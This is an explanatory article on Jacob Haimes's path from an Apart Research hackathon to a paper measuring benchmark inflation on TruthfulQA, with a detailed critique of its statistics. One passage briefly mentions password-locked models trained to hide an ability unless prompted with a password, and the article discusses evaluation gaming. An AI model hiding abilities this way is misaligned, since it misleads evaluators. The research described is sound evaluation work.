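# Jacob Haimes and Apart Research: from a weekend hackathon to published AI safety research

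## Apart Research's programmes and Haimes's situation in 2023

Apart Research is a nonprofit that runs weekend research competitions in AI safety and helps some of the teams publish their work. Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, took part in one of these competitions in November 2023, while he was looking for a way into the field. His team won, and its idea later became a paper.

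AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing aims their makers never intended, and of how to prevent it. Much of this work depends on measurement, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Haimes's team studied how trustworthy such scores are.

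Apart Research says it was founded in 2022. Its founder, Esben Kran, had studied cognitive science, co-founded a games studio and worked as a data scientist. Kran says in his Apart Research staff profile, *Esben Kran*, that he went to the San Francisco Bay Area that year hoping to work on brain-computer interfaces. Conversations with AI safety researchers there made him reconsider how soon there might be artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). He also noticed that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was already writing more than 15% of his code. He started Apart instead. The earliest hackathon announcement on LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, which lists posts on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, is dated 12 September 2022.

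### The weekend sprint

People usually start at Apart with a research sprint, or hackathon. This is a short event, usually held over a weekend, in which small teams carry out a first piece of research and write it up. Anyone may enter these events, which Apart at first called Alignment Jams.

The AI testing hackathon of 16 to 18 December 2022 is a fair example of the early format. Benchmarks were among its themes. Apart aimed it mainly at mid-career professionals but also welcomed people who could not code, and allowed teams of one to six. The event opened at 6 pm Central European Time on the Friday with an introduction and a talk by an invited expert. Work started at seven, with a free dinner for participants at the in-person sites, which included Paris, Delft and Aarhus. Everyone else worked online, mostly over the chat service Discord, where volunteer mentors answered questions. Apart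 also supplied templates of starter code. Teams had 47 hours, until 6 pm on the Sunday, to hand in a PDF report, and each then gave a five-minute presentation.

Few people spent all 47 hours on the hackathon. Participants in Apart's earlier hackathons had averaged about 16 hours, and one won a prize despite being at a retreat the same weekend.

Everyone who had submitted a project could vote on the others from Sunday to Wednesday. The judges would then meet to choose the top four, and Apart would announce the winners online on Thursday, 22 December. This is light review by academic standards, and rival entrants do part of it, so a prize is better evidence of a team's promise than of the soundness of its findings. In a November 2025 appeal for donations, Apart itself described the hackathon weekends as a way to filter for talent.

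### The fellowship in 2023

In 2023, promising teams could go on to the Apart Lab fellowship, a selective programme for turning early results into publishable papers. Apart Research described it in a funding proposal for the first half of 2024 on Manifund, a site where charitable projects look for donors. The fellowship ran online for three to six months. Fellows led their own projects and became first authors of the resulting papers. Apart gave them research guidance, a project manager, deadlines and a round of internal peer review before submission. It expected them to share their results with other researchers, subject to a policy on information that could help someone do harm.

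Alex Foote, a data scientist, had already gone from Apart's weekend hackathon on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, to being lead author of a publication at ICLR 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Another fellow, an undergraduate, credited Apart with bridging the gap between "a rough hackathon submission and a well-refined conference paper". Apart chose both cases for a funding appeal, so they don't show how the average fellow fared.

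In the same proposal, Apart asked for $30,000 to pay thirty fellows $1,000 each as they reached agreed milestones, a token sum for months of research. It also asked for $10,000 to buy 200 hours from senior outside mentors, which is under seven hours per fellow over half a year if split evenly. Most of the support therefore had to come from Apart's own small staff, and a good part of it was project management. Apart Research's *Research Project Manager*, a 2026 job advert, lists the manager's duties as holding kick-off meetings, reviewing proposals and drafts, checking that teams deliver what they promised, and putting them in touch with people who have the right expertise.

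Apart acknowledged that it might pick fellows who lacked the right skills, that fellows might spend too long on fruitless research, and that graduates might take industry jobs outside AI safety. To reduce the first risk, it planned to look more closely at how candidates researched and collaborated, both during the weekend sprint and during a trial period afterwards.

### Changes since 2023

In late 2024 Apart added a stage called the Studio between the sprint and the fellowship to make the process more efficient. Haimes's team won in 2023, before the Studio existed.

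According to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, the Studio begins by giving an invited team about two weeks to turn its hackathon report into a blog post that an outsider can follow. Apart wants less jargon, better plots, a comparison with the most similar earlier work, and perhaps more samples or an analysis of uncertainty. It advises against improving the method at this stage, because teams that try are likely to take on more than they can finish. The post is also the application to the rest of the Studio, but a team can choose to publish it and stop there.

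Those who stay spend about four more weeks on a formal research proposal, which may also serve as a grant application. Apart Research's participant guide, *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, says that teams must direct themselves. They fill in a short progress form each week and can book feedback sessions with Apart's staff. Apart then invites the teams with the most suitable proposals to the fellowship. It may also place reliable people from the other teams in accepted projects.

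Most sprint projects never reach the fellowship. Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, an undated page about the fellowships, reports that 5% to 20% of sprint projects receive a Studio invitation and about 40% of Studio participants advance to the fellowship. Together, these rates imply that about 2% to 8% of sprint projects become fellowship projects. Apart narrows the field on purpose, and the obvious reason is that later stages cost more per person. In its 2025 appeal, it put the cost of a hackathon for 300 or more people at about $12,500, or roughly $40 each, compared with $1,000 for each Studio participant and $5,000 for each fellow.

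The fellowship now comes in several forms. The remote version described on that undated page lasts 12 to 24 weeks and takes at least ten hours a week, which Apart considers compatible with a full-time job. Fellows get computing resources and travel support but by default no stipend. Apart also runs Partnered Fellowships, in which an outside organisation or expert defines the project. It recruits directly for some of these, so a newcomer can skip the hackathon. For a 2026 fellowship with Atlas Computing on using AI to write provably secure software, Apart took open applications from people who could spare at least eight hours a week.

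An in-person format also appeared in 2026. *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart's chief executive published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, describes the Apart Fellowship as an intensive programme of six to eight weeks in San Francisco and Berlin. Researchers work full-time on projects related to security. Mentors advise them remotely, and Apart provides research managers. A newcomer can fit ten hours a week around a job, but two months of full-time work in another city usually means leaving the job or taking a long break from it. The new format seems to be an addition rather than a replacement, since Apart was still recruiting a manager for "globally distributed" Studio and fellowship teams in the middle of 2026.

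The sprints have changed less. Apart held one on groups of interacting AI agents, the *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), online and in person on 6 to 8 November. The next, the *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), on 11 to 13 December, is about how to tell whether an AI agent involved in a security incident is acting alone or under a person's direction. It is free and fully online, with $8,000 in prize money, and people with no AI safety experience can still sign up. The submission form now includes a question about whether the team wants to publish, and selected teams continue through the Apart Fellowship. Apart's description of the event does not mention the Studio, so it is unclear whether the Studio survives as a separate stage.

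Hackathons are no longer Apart's main activity. Kran has moved to the board, and Jaime Raldúa Veuthey now runs the organisation. Apart's *About* page puts a new Research Division, which studies harmful manipulation by advanced AI, ahead of the sprints and fellowships. According to *Technical Project Manager*, another 2026 job advert from Apart, the division builds tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced AI models. Apart leads a group of organisations that won a 36-month contract for this work.

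### Haimes before the hackathon

None of these additions existed when Haimes was looking for an opening. In *Documenting Journey Into AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post, he introduced himself as having a master's degree in computational modelling and wanting to change careers. He had a stable part-time job and was committed to working in AI safety, but he had not yet found a mentor or a position.

Haimes had considered a doctorate focused on AI safety, but chose instead to build up skills independently and apply for jobs. Most of the people he consulted thought a doctorate is worthwhile when a student already knows which problem to work on, and he did not. He also reasoned that the field was small and growing, so early work could shape what came later, and that transformative AI might arrive too soon for him to spend years training.

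He began with courses. He took the AI governance course run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches introductory classes on AI safety, as part of a cohort, and was still working full-time when it started. He did the readings for the companion course, AI Safety Fundamentals, on his own. He also sought careers advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours and from AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that helps newcomers to the field. The advice he heard most often was that courses help up to a point, but contributing to research helps more.

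That was hard advice to follow. Most of the vacancies he found asked for at least five years of relevant work, or a master's degree with a doctorate preferred. The positions open to beginners were all highly competitive, and many required a move to Washington, San Francisco or London. Haimes concluded that the field's frequent calls for more people were meant for those with experience and credentials. Newcomers were told not to do a doctorate, but few places would take them without one. He attributed this largely to a shortage of mentors.

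He applied anyway to every opportunity open to him, and wrote to people and channels on Discord offering to help, but found "no traction". He had a technical degree and had done the introductory reading. By his own account, he lacked research experience in the field and someone to supervise him while he got it.

So he started to arrange projects himself. He met a researcher through his governance cohort, and the two began a project on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. He also saw a call for research leads from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of volunteers work on research projects. He doubted that he qualified, so he asked one of its organisers, Linda Linsefors, who told him he could be a good fit. He then drafted his research proposal several times, and thought the drafting alone had taught him a lot. Replying to a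 reader of the post who was in a similar position, he wrote that he had spent a good deal of time searching for opportunities, but that waiting for them had been much less effective than "forging opportunities myself".

The podcast was another of these self-made projects. Haimes proposed to record his own progress, including meetings with collaborators and mentors, so that people without a mentor could learn from the feedback he received. He posted the introductory episode on 22 October 2023. He still planned to apply to established programmes such as SERI-MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with experienced ones. He did not mention hackathons in the post, but an Apart sprint avoided several of the obstacles he had described, because it required no credentials, he could enter without moving, and it would take one weekend.

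## The hackathon project on inflated test scores and the paper that followed

The sprint Haimes entered in late November 2023 was about evaluations, the tests that researchers and companies use to find out what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Apart ran it with Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. In most public evaluations, the model may already have been trained on the questions, and Haimes's team chose to work on this problem.

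Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet, where most benchmark makers publish all of their questions and answers. Researchers call it contamination when this material ends up in a model's training data. The model can then do well by recalling answers, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle new questions of the same kind.

Researchers can measure the effect with a holdout set. Benchmark developers split their questions at random, publish one part and keep the other hidden. The two parts are then about equally hard, so a model that has seen neither should score about the same on both. If it does clearly better on the public part, publishing those questions must have helped it somehow. This comparison doesn't require access to the training data, which many companies keep secret.

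Few benchmarks have a hidden set of questions, and nobody can create one by splitting questions that are already public. The team proposed writing a substitute afterwards, which they later called a retro-holdout. Without a random split to make the comparison fair, whoever writes the new questions has to show in some other way that they are no harder than the old ones, which turned out to be most of the work.

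### The weekend

Haimes, Alice Rigg and Cenny Wenner took part as independent researchers, and the fourth team member, Lucie Philippon, came from EffiSciences. Haimes recorded their meetings and released them on his podcast, Into AI Safety, starting on 8 January 2024. The reading list for the first *HACKATHON* episode included work on tests written by language models and on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

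At the second recorded meeting, the team heard two pitches. One was to extend earlier work on password-locked models, which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The other, retroactive holdout sets, became the project, although it got about 11 minutes of discussion and the locked models about 18, according to the timestamps that Into AI Safety published.

In *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, Haimes, Philippon and colleagues (2023) wrote that they thought inflated scores mattered because they expected governments to base AI regulation on evaluations. This would give companies a reason to tune their models to the test, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars to emissions tests. They were mainly interested in what they called implicit gaming, in which developers raise a score without meaning to, for instance by training on text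 that contains the questions.

They tested for it with TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark of questions designed to elicit common false beliefs. One question is about when brain plasticity stops. The right answer is that it lasts through adulthood, and the wrong options include "at 25". The team made two new sets of questions to match the benchmark's Misconceptions category, which has 100 questions. They wrote 24 by hand, using lists of common misconceptions from Wikipedia and an infographic. They also had GPT-4 generate 99 more and checked them. Then they dropped 27 of these at random so that davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, would score the same on the generated set as on TruthfulQA.

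| Model | TruthfulQA Misconceptions (100 questions) | Hand-written set (24) | GPT-4-generated set (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 36% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86% | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 93% | 75% | 93% |

The newest GPT-4 did equally well on TruthfulQA and the generated set, so the team tentatively concluded that it may have avoided implicit gaming. It scored 18 points lower on the hand-written set, but that set had only 24 questions. Haimes and colleagues did not want to conclude anything from so few, and described the difference between the old and new questions as not statistically significant.

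The scores support that verdict less well than one might expect. The 18-point gap is between 93 right answers out of 100 and 18 out of 24. If the model were equally good at both sets, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about 2% under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such proportions. So bad luck is not a very good explanation, but the hand-written questions may simply have been harder for GPT-4.

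The generated set has a worse problem. The team had matched its difficulty to TruthfulQA's using davinci-002, yet GPT-3.5 scored 24 points higher on it than on TruthfulQA. So two sets that are equally hard for a weak model can differ greatly in difficulty for a stronger one. GPT-4 could also probably answer most of the questions it had written.

The team had little time to check how similar the sets were. They gave GPT-4 a quiz of 14 groups of three questions, each with one new question and two from TruthfulQA. It picked out the new one 7 times. They found this promising, although guessing would have produced four or five correct answers. With only 14 groups, the quiz was too small to tell much either way.

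For a weekend, it was still a clever idea with a working demonstration, and the project won first place.

### Ten months later

The paper came out as a preprint in September 2024, and its result for GPT-4 was in the opposite direction from the hackathon's. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the public questions than on their new ones. They call this difference benchmark inflation. They do not discuss the hackathon finding or explain why the result changed, but they had replaced much of the original project.

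They wrote a new question set, Retro-Misconceptions, without using a language model at any stage, so that no model's habits could affect the result. Some of the questions in TruthfulQA, the public set, had been filtered by discarding every one that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. The rest were written later in the same spirit, without that filter. Imitating the filtered questions would have required the same version of GPT-3, which is no longer available, so the paper covers only the unfiltered questions in the Misconceptions category.

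The team scored answers more carefully for the paper than for the hackathon project. TruthfulQA's original method needs the probability that a model assigns to each answer, which companies such as OpenAI no longer provided, so in both projects the team showed the model a list of options and asked it to choose. For the paper, they also rotated the order of the options and asked each question at least five times, continuing until one answer led every other by three. If no answer had that lead after 100 attempts, they used the most frequent one.

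The author list changed too. Haimes and Wenner stayed and shared first authorship. Kunvar Thaman, Vassil Tashev, Clement Neo, Jason Schreiber and Esben Kran joined them. Kran, Apart's founder, had helped organise the hackathon. Rigg and Philippon were no longer authors, but Haimes and colleagues thanked them in a shorter workshop version of the paper. They also thanked two people who had helped with the dataset, and wrote that the research would not have been possible without Apart's funding and support.

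Two workshops accepted the shorter version in 2024. In slides for a talk that year, Haimes and colleagues name them as DMLR, at the machine-learning conference ICML, and CONDA, a data contamination workshop at the language-processing conference ACL. Both acceptances were non-archival, so the workshops did not formally publish the paper and the team could still submit it elsewhere. By then they had also submitted to the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and were waiting for reviews. The full version of September 2024 was a preprint.

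### How to build a retro-holdout

Haimes and his colleagues based each new question on a public one, which they drew at random and did not use again. They kept close to its topic, sentence structure and number of answer options. They had first studied the quirks of the public set: many questions begin with "What happens if", the United States comes up more than any other country, and "I have no comment" is nearly always the right answer when it is an option. The new set had to share these quirks and contain similar mistakes. It could not include discoveries or cultural references from after TruthfulQA's release.

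Early drafts of the new questions failed the similarity tests, so the authors built tools to find out how they differed from the old ones. One tool highlighted the text that a classifier relied on to tell the two sets apart. It often highlighted full stops, which didn't help much, so they switched to comparing how often words and pairs of words occurred in each set. They revised the new questions until none of the four tests found a difference between the sets at the usual 5% significance level.

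If the two sets are equally hard, models too old to have learned from TruthfulQA should score about the same on both. The team tested three such models, GPT-NeoX 20B, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002. These models are weak, and a weak model can score the same on two sets just because it can't answer the harder questions in either. To improve the models' performance, the team also ran them with five worked examples, with a more helpful prompt, and with permission to give several answers. The scores on the two sets differed by 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points respectively.

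The researchers trained BERT, a language model well suited to classifying text, on four-fifths of the questions and asked it to label the remaining fifth as old or new. They repeated this until it had labelled every question. It was right 53.7% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

A **sentence embedding** is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Haimes and colleagues used embeddings to calculate the average similarity between questions within each set. They then pooled the two sets and split them at random 10,000 times to see what averages chance would produce. In the workshop version, they specify that both sets must land between 5% and 95% on the resulting scale. TruthfulQA landed at 6.67% and the new set at 93.48%, so both passed, but by less than their error margins of nearly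 2 points.

The researchers recruited 23 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person studied ten labelled questions from TruthfulQA and ten from the new set, then looked at ten groups of three questions. Each group had two questions from TruthfulQA and one new one, which they had to pick out. They were right in 72 of 230 trials (31.3%), while guessing would give 33.3%. GPT-4o did no better, at 28%.

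The human test could have missed some real ability to recognise the new questions. With 230 trials and a one-in-three chance of success, the standard error is √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 230), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the judges needed about 91 correct answers (39.5%) to differ significantly from guessing. If people could recognise one new question in 14 and guessed at the rest, they would be right 38% of the time, and a test of this size would miss that about two times in three. If they could recognise one in eight, it would still miss it about one time in four. These figures treat all 230 answers as independent, but each person gave ten of them, so the real test was probably somewhat weaker.

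The judges also could not tell whether the new questions were harder. They compared wording and topic, and two questions can look alike even if one is about a much better-known myth.

### The results for 20 models

The researchers compared 20 models and found scores inflated by up to 16 points. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. It affected both downloadable models and ones available only through a company's service, including Anthropic's Claude. The earlier ICML abstract of *Benchmark Inflation* covered 16 models and gave a maximum of 10 points.

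The authors spent less than $1,000 in total on computing for about 200 experiments, and evaluating one model cost between $1 and $50. The main expense was the time people spent writing and revising the questions.

Separate evidence suggests that some of these models had seen TruthfulQA. Deng and colleagues had hidden one wrong answer in each of several TruthfulQA questions and asked models to fill it in. ChatGPT reproduced the missing answer word for word in 10% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and Mistral 7B in 15%, which is hard to do without having seen the benchmark. But the three models rank in the reverse order for inflation, with Mistral having the smallest gap. Haimes and colleagues had expected the two measures to rise together, and rightly point out that three models are too few to settle whether they do.

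Zhang and colleagues did a similar project at about the same time. They wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a public benchmark of school mathematics. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, though the drop was smaller for models available only through a company's service. To avoid contaminating their test, they published only 50 problems and planned to hold back the rest until the best open models passed 95% or the end of 2025.

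Haimes and colleagues ran those 50 problems through their own tests, and the problems failed. The classifier distinguished them from GSM8k slightly but significantly more often than chance, and on the embedding test the two sets came out at 3.02% and 98.7%, outside the limits. The researchers take this as a sign of how strict their standard is. It also means their own pass and GSM1k's failure were a few points apart. The 50 problems may not be typical of the other thousand.

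### Does the gap come from exposure?

The argument is that if the old and new questions could have come from the same source, and a model does better on the old ones by more than chance allows, then exposure to the old ones must explain the difference. The first condition is the weak point, because a test that finds no difference between two sets doesn't show that they are equal, and the smaller the sample, the easier the test is to pass. A stricter approach would set a maximum acceptable difference in advance and require evidence that the real one is smaller. Haimes and his co-authors also revised their questions until the set passed, which makes passing weaker evidence than it would be for a set written without such feedback.

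Difficulty matters most here, and the evidence on it is fairly imprecise. The margins of error were 7.4 points for Babbage-002 and 8.0 for Davinci-002. The measured difference for Davinci-002 was 3.3 points, so the true difference could be about 11, as large as GPT-4's entire inflation. The margin for GPT-NeoX was only 2.8 points, but it probably leaves out part of the uncertainty. It matches the 2.84 points by which that model's TruthfulQA score typically varied between repeated runs, and that variation does not include the effect of chance in which questions are in the set.

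Even a perfect match on old models would leave some doubt, because in the hackathon GPT-3.5 did much better on a set that the team had matched on davinci-002. Retro-Misconceptions was made far more carefully than that generated set, and the extra prompting techniques help, but they cannot make a 2021-era model as capable as GPT-4.

The results for the 20 models also aren't independent, because all the models answered the same questions. If the new questions happened to be harder, all 20 would tend to look inflated. The Misconceptions category has only 100 public questions, and the paper uses just some of them. With so few questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 8.5 points for a single model that gets about 60% right, as a version of Mistral 7B did in the hackathon.

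The paper's conclusion that evaluation gaming is "undeniably occurring" is therefore too strong. Exposure is a likely explanation for the larger gaps, especially as Deng and colleagues found direct signs of it, but the exact figures are uncertain and come from one category of one benchmark. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet guarantee that the method works for other benchmarks. Their poster described the results as preliminary, which seems about right.

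Inflated scores also don't show what developers did or intended. The paper defines evaluation gaming broadly enough to include accidents, yet it also says that without oversight developers "will game evaluations", which sounds like an accusation. The hackathon report has a more useful list of possible causes, all of which could produce the same gap. A company might train on the benchmark by accident, or on the Wikipedia pages behind its questions. It might also choose whichever version of a model scores best, or deliberately train on the answers.

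Parts of the dataset went online at the start of 2024, so Haimes and coauthors guarantee it only for models trained on data from before then, which excludes current models. For the longer term, they propose that benchmark makers hold back some questions from the beginning, regularly compare scores on the public and hidden questions, and retire the benchmark once they find significant inflation. They admit that this would be a heavy burden, since no existing platform makes it easy. In December 2025, Haimes released a podcast episode with the researcher Sean McGregor about why evaluating AI systems has become so difficult, including the breakdown of benchmarking.

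## Haimes's move to Apart's staff and his view of how newcomers get in

Haimes joined Apart's staff before he had a finished paper, so the paper can't be what got him the job. His team won the hackathon in late November 2023, and his résumé lists his job at Apart as starting in February 2024, about seven months before the benchmark paper came out as a preprint. When Apart hired him, it had seen at most a winning weekend report, some early work on extending it, and whatever he had done before.

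He already had a degree in mechanical engineering as well as his master's, and had published two robotics papers. From May 2022 to January 2024 he helped run the information systems of a healthcare company, including its move to electronic patient records. He was new to AI safety but not to research or technical projects, and someone without that background might not have got the same offer after the same weekend.

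In February 2024 he also began leading discussion groups for BlueDot Impact's introductory course and writing grants at the Odyssean Institute for a project on advanced machine learning. He started all three roles that month, so the Apart job was probably part-time, though he does not give his hours.

### The job at Apart

Haimes calls himself a research project manager, but Apart has used other titles for him. It introduced him as a fellow when he gave a talk at its June 2024 hackathon on detecting deception by AI models. He may have been both, managing other people's projects while he finished his own paper with Apart's support. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, however, Apart listed him as a research assistant and gave the title of research project manager to a colleague, Natalia Pérez-Campanero. The list may just have been out of date, but the difference is a reason not to infer too much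 seniority from the title he uses.

Haimes says he manages teams whose members live in different places and work on AI safety, security, governance and ethics. He also revises the fellowship's curriculum and tools, and helps researchers explain their work more clearly. He reports that his teams had six workshop acceptances in 2024. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conferences they accompany. He does not name the six papers, so one of them may be his own.

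Haimes's job at Apart could include finding people for research teams. In March 2024 Apart held a hackathon with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Apart Research reported that the hackathon led to five research projects in the fellowship. One was *Rethinking CyberSecEval*. It critiques a set of security tests by Meta, and a NeurIPS workshop accepted it that year. Haimes, who was working with the team, thought it needed a security expert and knew one, Zainab Majid, from a BlueDot course. In *Building Asymmetric Defense w/ Zainab Majid*, a 2026 episode of his podcast Into AI Safety, Majid recalled that she had been tempted to explain away her years of investigating cyberattacks, and that he had persuaded her they were a strength in AI safety. He then invited her onto the team. Later he recommended her to Esben Kran, who introduced her to a future co-founder of her security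 company.

His current role is less clear. In February 2026 he still said he worked with Apart. His website listed the project manager role in March, but it gives no dates and includes jobs he had already left. In June, Apart was advertising for a research project manager, who could be his replacement or an additional hire.

### How he got there

Haimes wrote in an online comment that Apart had helped him start his career in AI safety, and that "without them I wouldn't be where I am now". He didn't single out the hackathon there, so the view that winning it led to the job is an inference from the dates. The inference is reasonable, since he had found no opening before the event and had a position within about three months of it.

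Around that time, Haimes was preparing an application to Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which offered grants to people changing careers. Kran, who then ran Apart, spent more than 40 minutes going through the draft with him, covering the proposal, personal statement, budget and CV. Haimes released the recording in February 2024 as Into AI Safety's *FEEDBACK*, with a copy of the application as it stood on the day they spoke. By then, Open Philanthropy had turned him down.

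So by the time the episode came out, Kran, the head of Apart, had read Haimes's CV and discussed his plans with him at length. That may have helped Haimes get the job as much as the prize did. Kran had also helped organise the hackathon, and the two may have met through it, in which case the event still led to the opportunity. Neither has explained publicly how the hire came about, and it is not known whether Haimes had the job offer before he heard from Open Philanthropy.

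### His argument about mentors

Before any of this, Haimes had a theory of why newcomers who skipped a doctorate got stuck. In his 2023 forum post, he wrote that a doctorate provides a fairly stable salary for three to five years, and practice at research under someone who knows much more about it.

He argued that newcomers could, in theory, get that kind of supervision outside universities. But the field was growing so quickly that its experts could not guide every newcomer, continue their own research and still have a reasonable life outside work. If they could not spend many more hours mentoring, they had to reach more people in each hour.

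In *Into AI Safety Podcast*, Haimes (2023) hoped the show would be a "mentorship proxy" for other people making the same change. He accepted that listening would be worse than having a mentor. He also saw that the plan might look like a way to get the best mentors for himself, so he asked people to ignore the podcast when deciding whether to help him, and promised to mentor others once he could.

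The diagnosis has held up fairly well. In a February 2026 episode, Haimes interviewed Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, the mentoring programme Haimes had once planned to apply to. Kidd still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. His job gives him an interest in thinking so, but MATS accepts only about 7% of applicants, and Apart wrote in late 2025 that it could not support all the qualified people who applied.

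The remedy is harder to defend. Haimes said it was his intuition that feedback given to one person would often be useful to others, but he offered no evidence. This is plausible for something like a grant budget, where many applicants make the same mistakes. It is much less plausible for research itself, because nobody watches podcast listeners work and corrects them. Haimes himself said in the same conversation with Kidd that the best way anyone has found to teach research is for someone who knows how to do it to watch a student do it many times, offering pointers and catching bad habits. He thought this was why the PhD exists.

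A mentor who has seen someone's work can also give them a reference, which they can't get from a recording. That reference may be as valuable as the mentor's advice. Kidd thought that many MATS graduates had done well partly because leading researchers gave them references.

### The podcast as a record

For a few months Haimes did what he had proposed. He released the recordings of his team's hackathon meetings and an interview with his teammate Alice Rigg about applications.

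These early episodes are unusual because he made them before he knew how things would turn out. Most career advice comes from people looking back on a success, who tend to leave out what didn't work. Haimes published the failed grant application along with the winning hackathon project. He planned to edit the recordings down to the most important parts, so they are still selective.

The podcast did not stay a diary for long. After starting at Apart, Haimes announced that he would restructure it, and at first he intended to remove some older episodes. He changed his mind after taking advice, according to a note in Into AI Safety's *Jacob Haimes*, a list of the episodes he appears in. Since then he has mostly interviewed other people, on subjects ranging from universal basic income to the psychological harm chatbots can do. A few episodes are still about getting into AI safety, including a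 conversation with an organiser who had been through three layoffs in the tech industry.

### What he tells newcomers

In 2023, Haimes advised readers to make their own opportunities, and he suggested starting with a BlueDot course. He recommended joining a cohort even to people who had already done the readings alone, because other participants could become collaborators, as one had for him. In 2025, he recommended BlueDot as an employer, having enjoyed working for it as a course facilitator.

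His own story only partly fits the advice about making opportunities. He created the podcast, which gave him a reason to sit down with Kran, but Apart had already organised the hackathon and opened it to anyone. His contribution was to enter it, record it and keep working on the idea afterwards.

By 2026 he was also telling people not to discount the expertise they already had, much as he had told Majid. He described himself to Kidd as an "amplifier", Kidd's word for people who can follow research but spend their time managing and supporting the people who do it. Kidd said AI safety organisations with roughly 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers more than any other kind of hire. Haimes thought that people with technical training avoided such jobs because of a stigma. He had noticed people look disappointed when someone at a gathering said they worked in operations. Kidd objected that operations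 and research management are different jobs, and that MATS had plenty of operations applicants and hired only 2% or 3% of them.

Haimes's own job at Apart was a supporting role rather than a research post, which newcomers may not realise when they hear that he went from a hackathon to a job in AI safety. Supporting jobs may be easier to get. In June 2026, Apart's advert on the 80,000 Hours job board was open to people with one to four years of experience, fewer than the five years that had frustrated Haimes in 2023.

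The two men disagreed more about where to live. Kidd thought anyone in the United States who wants a technical job in AI safety should obviously move to the San Francisco Bay Area if they can afford to, because people there share so much knowledge that never gets published. Haimes lives in Colorado, works for remote organisations and does not want to move, though he granted that being in the Bay Area has some value. His career shows that a person can get into the field from elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence against Kidd's advice, which was about technical jobs. Kidd also recalled that a lot of people went to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022 and very few of them found jobs.

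### What a weekend can do about the shortage

Haimes does not say in these posts and interviews whether he thinks hackathons solve the problem he described. In his hour-and-a-half conversation with Kidd, which was largely about training researchers, he brought up Apart's fellowship but not its hackathons. His views on mentoring do have implications for hackathons, though.

If people learn research by doing it repeatedly while someone experienced watches, one weekend can't teach them much, because it gives them a single attempt and Apart provides most of its guidance later. For those who get that far, a hackathon lets mentors see a piece of work before deciding whom to take on, which helps them spend their time well but doesn't give them more of it.

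Haimes told Kidd of a related worry: programmes try to attract as many people as possible and then support the strongest, which leaves many others convinced that AI safety is urgent but unable to get help contributing to it. He was talking about the field in general, and used himself as an example of someone who would not move, but the description also fits hackathons well. By the time of its 2025 appeal, Apart had had more than 3,500 participants in 42 sprints and 105 people in its fellowship, or about 3%. Some of the others surely wanted only an interesting weekend, and some will have found help elsewhere. The hackathons may have left the rest among the people waiting for a mentor.

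A lack of willing experts may be only part of the reason for the queue. Kidd said that 275 people had applied to be mentors in the coming summer's MATS programme, and that it had to reject about 80% of them. He thought at least 100 of those rejected were good enough, and he passed such names on to other programmes. Some of them may only want to supervise full-time, highly selected fellows like those MATS attracts. Still, the surplus of applicants suggests that part of the shortage is in the money and staff needed to match mentors with newcomers and keep the projects going.

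Haimes works in that gap. In the same appeal, Apart named strong research management as one way it helps people from outside universities, and it budgeted for the equivalent of eight full-time staff to run its events and support at least 30 fellows at a time. A project manager can take over the routine supervision, so a senior researcher only has to supply expert judgement. This comes closer than the podcast did to letting mentors help more newcomers in the same amount of time, because someone is looking at each newcomer's work.

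Haimes also kept his promise to help others. About four months after making it, he was leading weekly BlueDot groups, and by February 2025 he had worked closely with more than 45 people on the course. If the hackathon helped keep him in the field, it also contributed a little to this teaching.

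## What is known about hackathons as a way into AI safety research

Haimes had a job in the field within about three months of his hackathon, which is unusual. By the time Apart Research appealed for donations in the first half of 2025, only about 3% of its sprint participants had become fellows. In the appeal, Apart reported 22 peer-reviewed publications and 26 placements at more than 20 organisations. That is about one placement for every 135 participants.

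These figures don't give a newcomer's odds, because they don't follow one group of people from start to finish. Anyone who entered a first sprint in early 2025 counts as a participant but had no time to complete a fellowship. The Studio was only a few months old, and 40 people had gone through it. It is also unclear whether someone who entered three sprints counts once or three times, and whether all 26 people with placements had been fellows.

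Many people counted as participants probably never finish a project. A January 2026 hackathon drew more than 500 participants but produced only 70 projects, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*. If everyone had finished, there would have been about seven people per project, but teams at some of Apart's in-person sites in 2026 averaged two or three. Over the first 42 sprints, teams submitted 485 reports. If each report had three authors, about 1,450 people finished a project, and the 105 fellows would be about 7% of them. People who finish a project therefore seem to have a good deal better chance of becoming fellows than participants overall.

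Apart has published larger totals since, but seems to have updated only some of them.

| Period | Sprints | Participants | Reports | Fellows | Papers | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
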